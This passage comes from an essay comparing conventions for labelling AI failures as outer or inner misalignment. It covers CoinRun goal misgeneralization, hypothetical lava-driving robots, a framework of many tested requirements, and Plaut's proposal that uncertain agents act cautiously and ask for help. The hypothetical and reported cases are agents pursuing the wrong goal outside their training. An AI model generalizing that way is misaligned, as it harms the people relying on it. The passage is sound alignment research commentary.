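A convention can't justify an unqualified claim. Without a stated convention, "This failure is inner misalignment" may be true of six rows of the table or of none, depending on what the speaker meant.

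### The objective and the distribution as a pair

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from how to classify the procedure for sampling training situations and actions. Friedl and colleagues treat this procedure as a separate part of a training strategy, alongside the objective and the learning algorithm. The outer–inner split has only two categories, so the sampling has to be grouped with one of the other parts. Wentworth groups it with the objective, while under the feedback convention it stays with the algorithm. In CoinRun, the objective was fine and the algorithm learned to play very well, but the sampling was too narrow, so the failure counts as outer misalignment under Wentworth's grouping and inner under the feedback convention.

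A middle position is that the objective and the distribution belong together, and getting only one of them right is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, use "proxy" for whatever a system learns from in place of what people want. A proxy includes a loss function (a score to minimize, or a reward with its sign reversed) and a data distribution. Someone may choose the wrong loss, or the loss may be right and the distribution wrong, as when a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields misses a cow on sand.

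The arithmetic of averages supports treating them as a pair. A policy h has the average loss

Σ D(x) · ℓ(h, x),

where D(x) is how often situation x occurs and ℓ(h, x) is the loss there. Only the product counts. Suppose a road hazard comes up in one drive in 1,000 and hitting it costs 10, which adds 0.01 to the average. Raising the cost to 100 makes that 0.1. So does keeping the cost at 10 and making the hazard appear in one drive in 100. The two changes favour almost exactly the same policies, although a real network might learn more smoothly from one than from the other. It makes little sense to insist that the penalty was really too small, or that the hazard was really too rare.

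The equivalence fails when a hazard never appears in training, because a penalty of any size multiplied by a frequency of zero is zero. The lava robots are in this position. For every possible policy, A's and B's tables give the same average on lava-free levels, so they are equivalent as training signals.

### Many requirements instead of one reward

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with a large collection of requirements. Each has its own loss ℓ, its own distribution D, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. If 𝒯 is the distribution from which requirements come, the aim is to find a policy h that minimizes

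P[average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ],

the probability that h fails a requirement drawn from 𝒯.

They use self-driving as their example. A car that learns by imitating people will pick up their habit of rolling through stop signs, which is a fault in the loss. It may also neglect rare hazards, because the average hardly registers them. Here are two invented models, with hazards in one case out of 10,000:

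| | Loss on ordinary roads | Loss in hazards | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.1000 |
| Careful model | 0.101 | 0.1 | 0.1010 |

The smooth model does better on average because its slight advantage on ordinary roads makes up for its worse performance on hazards. If ordinary driving and hazards are separate requirements, with thresholds of 0.11 and 0.2, the careful model meets both and the smooth one fails on hazards.

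One can test whether a system meets requirements it didn't train on by drawing new requirements from 𝒯. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the test uses 120 new requirements with 35 fresh examples each, or 4,200 examples in all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a system that misses more than 5 percent of requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

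This approach doesn't classify failures as outer or inner. If "stay out of lava" is among the requirements, both lava robots fail it equally, whatever their designers' tables contain. Identical systems therefore get identical verdicts, as the bookkeeping argument requires of any property of the system. The drawback is that designer A can't learn about the missing minus sign from the test.

The approach also still requires someone to choose a distribution, this time of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all the guarantees are relative to that choice. If nobody thought to include lava in the requirements, a system can pass all 120 tests and still drive into it. They suggest that an AI could help by proposing requirements, but it might miss the same cases as the system it is testing.

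### Drawing the line at what appeared in training

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) classifies failures almost entirely by how they relate to the training distribution. It treats many safety failures as misgeneralization, meaning incorrect behaviour under distribution shift, and excludes any problem that also appeared in training, whether developers saw it and left it alone or it was too rare for them to notice.

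Plaut's rule separates the boat from the other six failures, as the feedback convention does. The two differ when bad behaviour appears in training, is correctly penalized and persists. That failure is inner under the feedback convention, because the feedback was correct, but it isn't misgeneralization under Plaut's rule. It is also the only kind of failure that Wentworth originally counted as inner.

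Plaut's dividing line can be as sensitive to small changes in the training data as any of the others. If one level with a misplaced coin were added to CoinRun's 100,000 training levels and the agent ran past the coin, that level would hardly change what the agent learns. But the problem would then have appeared in training, so the rule, read literally, would no longer count the same behaviour in later tests as misgeneralization.

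The agenda doesn't need a sharp line, however, because its recommendation is about what an agent should do when it's unsure. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit the training data. The robot can't work out which is right by generalizing better, because the data don't contain the answer. Plaut thinks it should recognize that the situation is unfamiliar, act cautiously and ask for help.

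Plaut and colleagues tested ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help in CoinRun. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and the aim was to score well while asking rarely. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked when the agent wasn't confident about its next action. The other gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level went on. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If a mistake does immediate damage, as when a robot enters lava, the request for help can come too late.

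### What a designer would do differently

The views give different advice to someone whose robot has just driven into lava. Shah's would be to leave the label out of the report and write down that training had no lava, along with whatever the table says about it. Leong would ask which team had agreed to deal with unfamiliar terrain. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework suggests making lava a requirement with its own tests, and then checking the robot on other requirements that it hasn't trained on. Plaut would want the next robot to stop at the edge and call someone. (It had better call a person, because designer A's table would tell it to go ahead.)

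A defender of the labels would start with the score convention. Giving an engineer only the label tests how much that adds. An engineer told that B's failure is inner adds lava levels, and the robot learns to go round the lava. If the engineer is told that A's failure is outer and corrects the table, retraining on the old levels still produces the same robot. An engineer who has the table and the list of training levels can repair both robots without the label.
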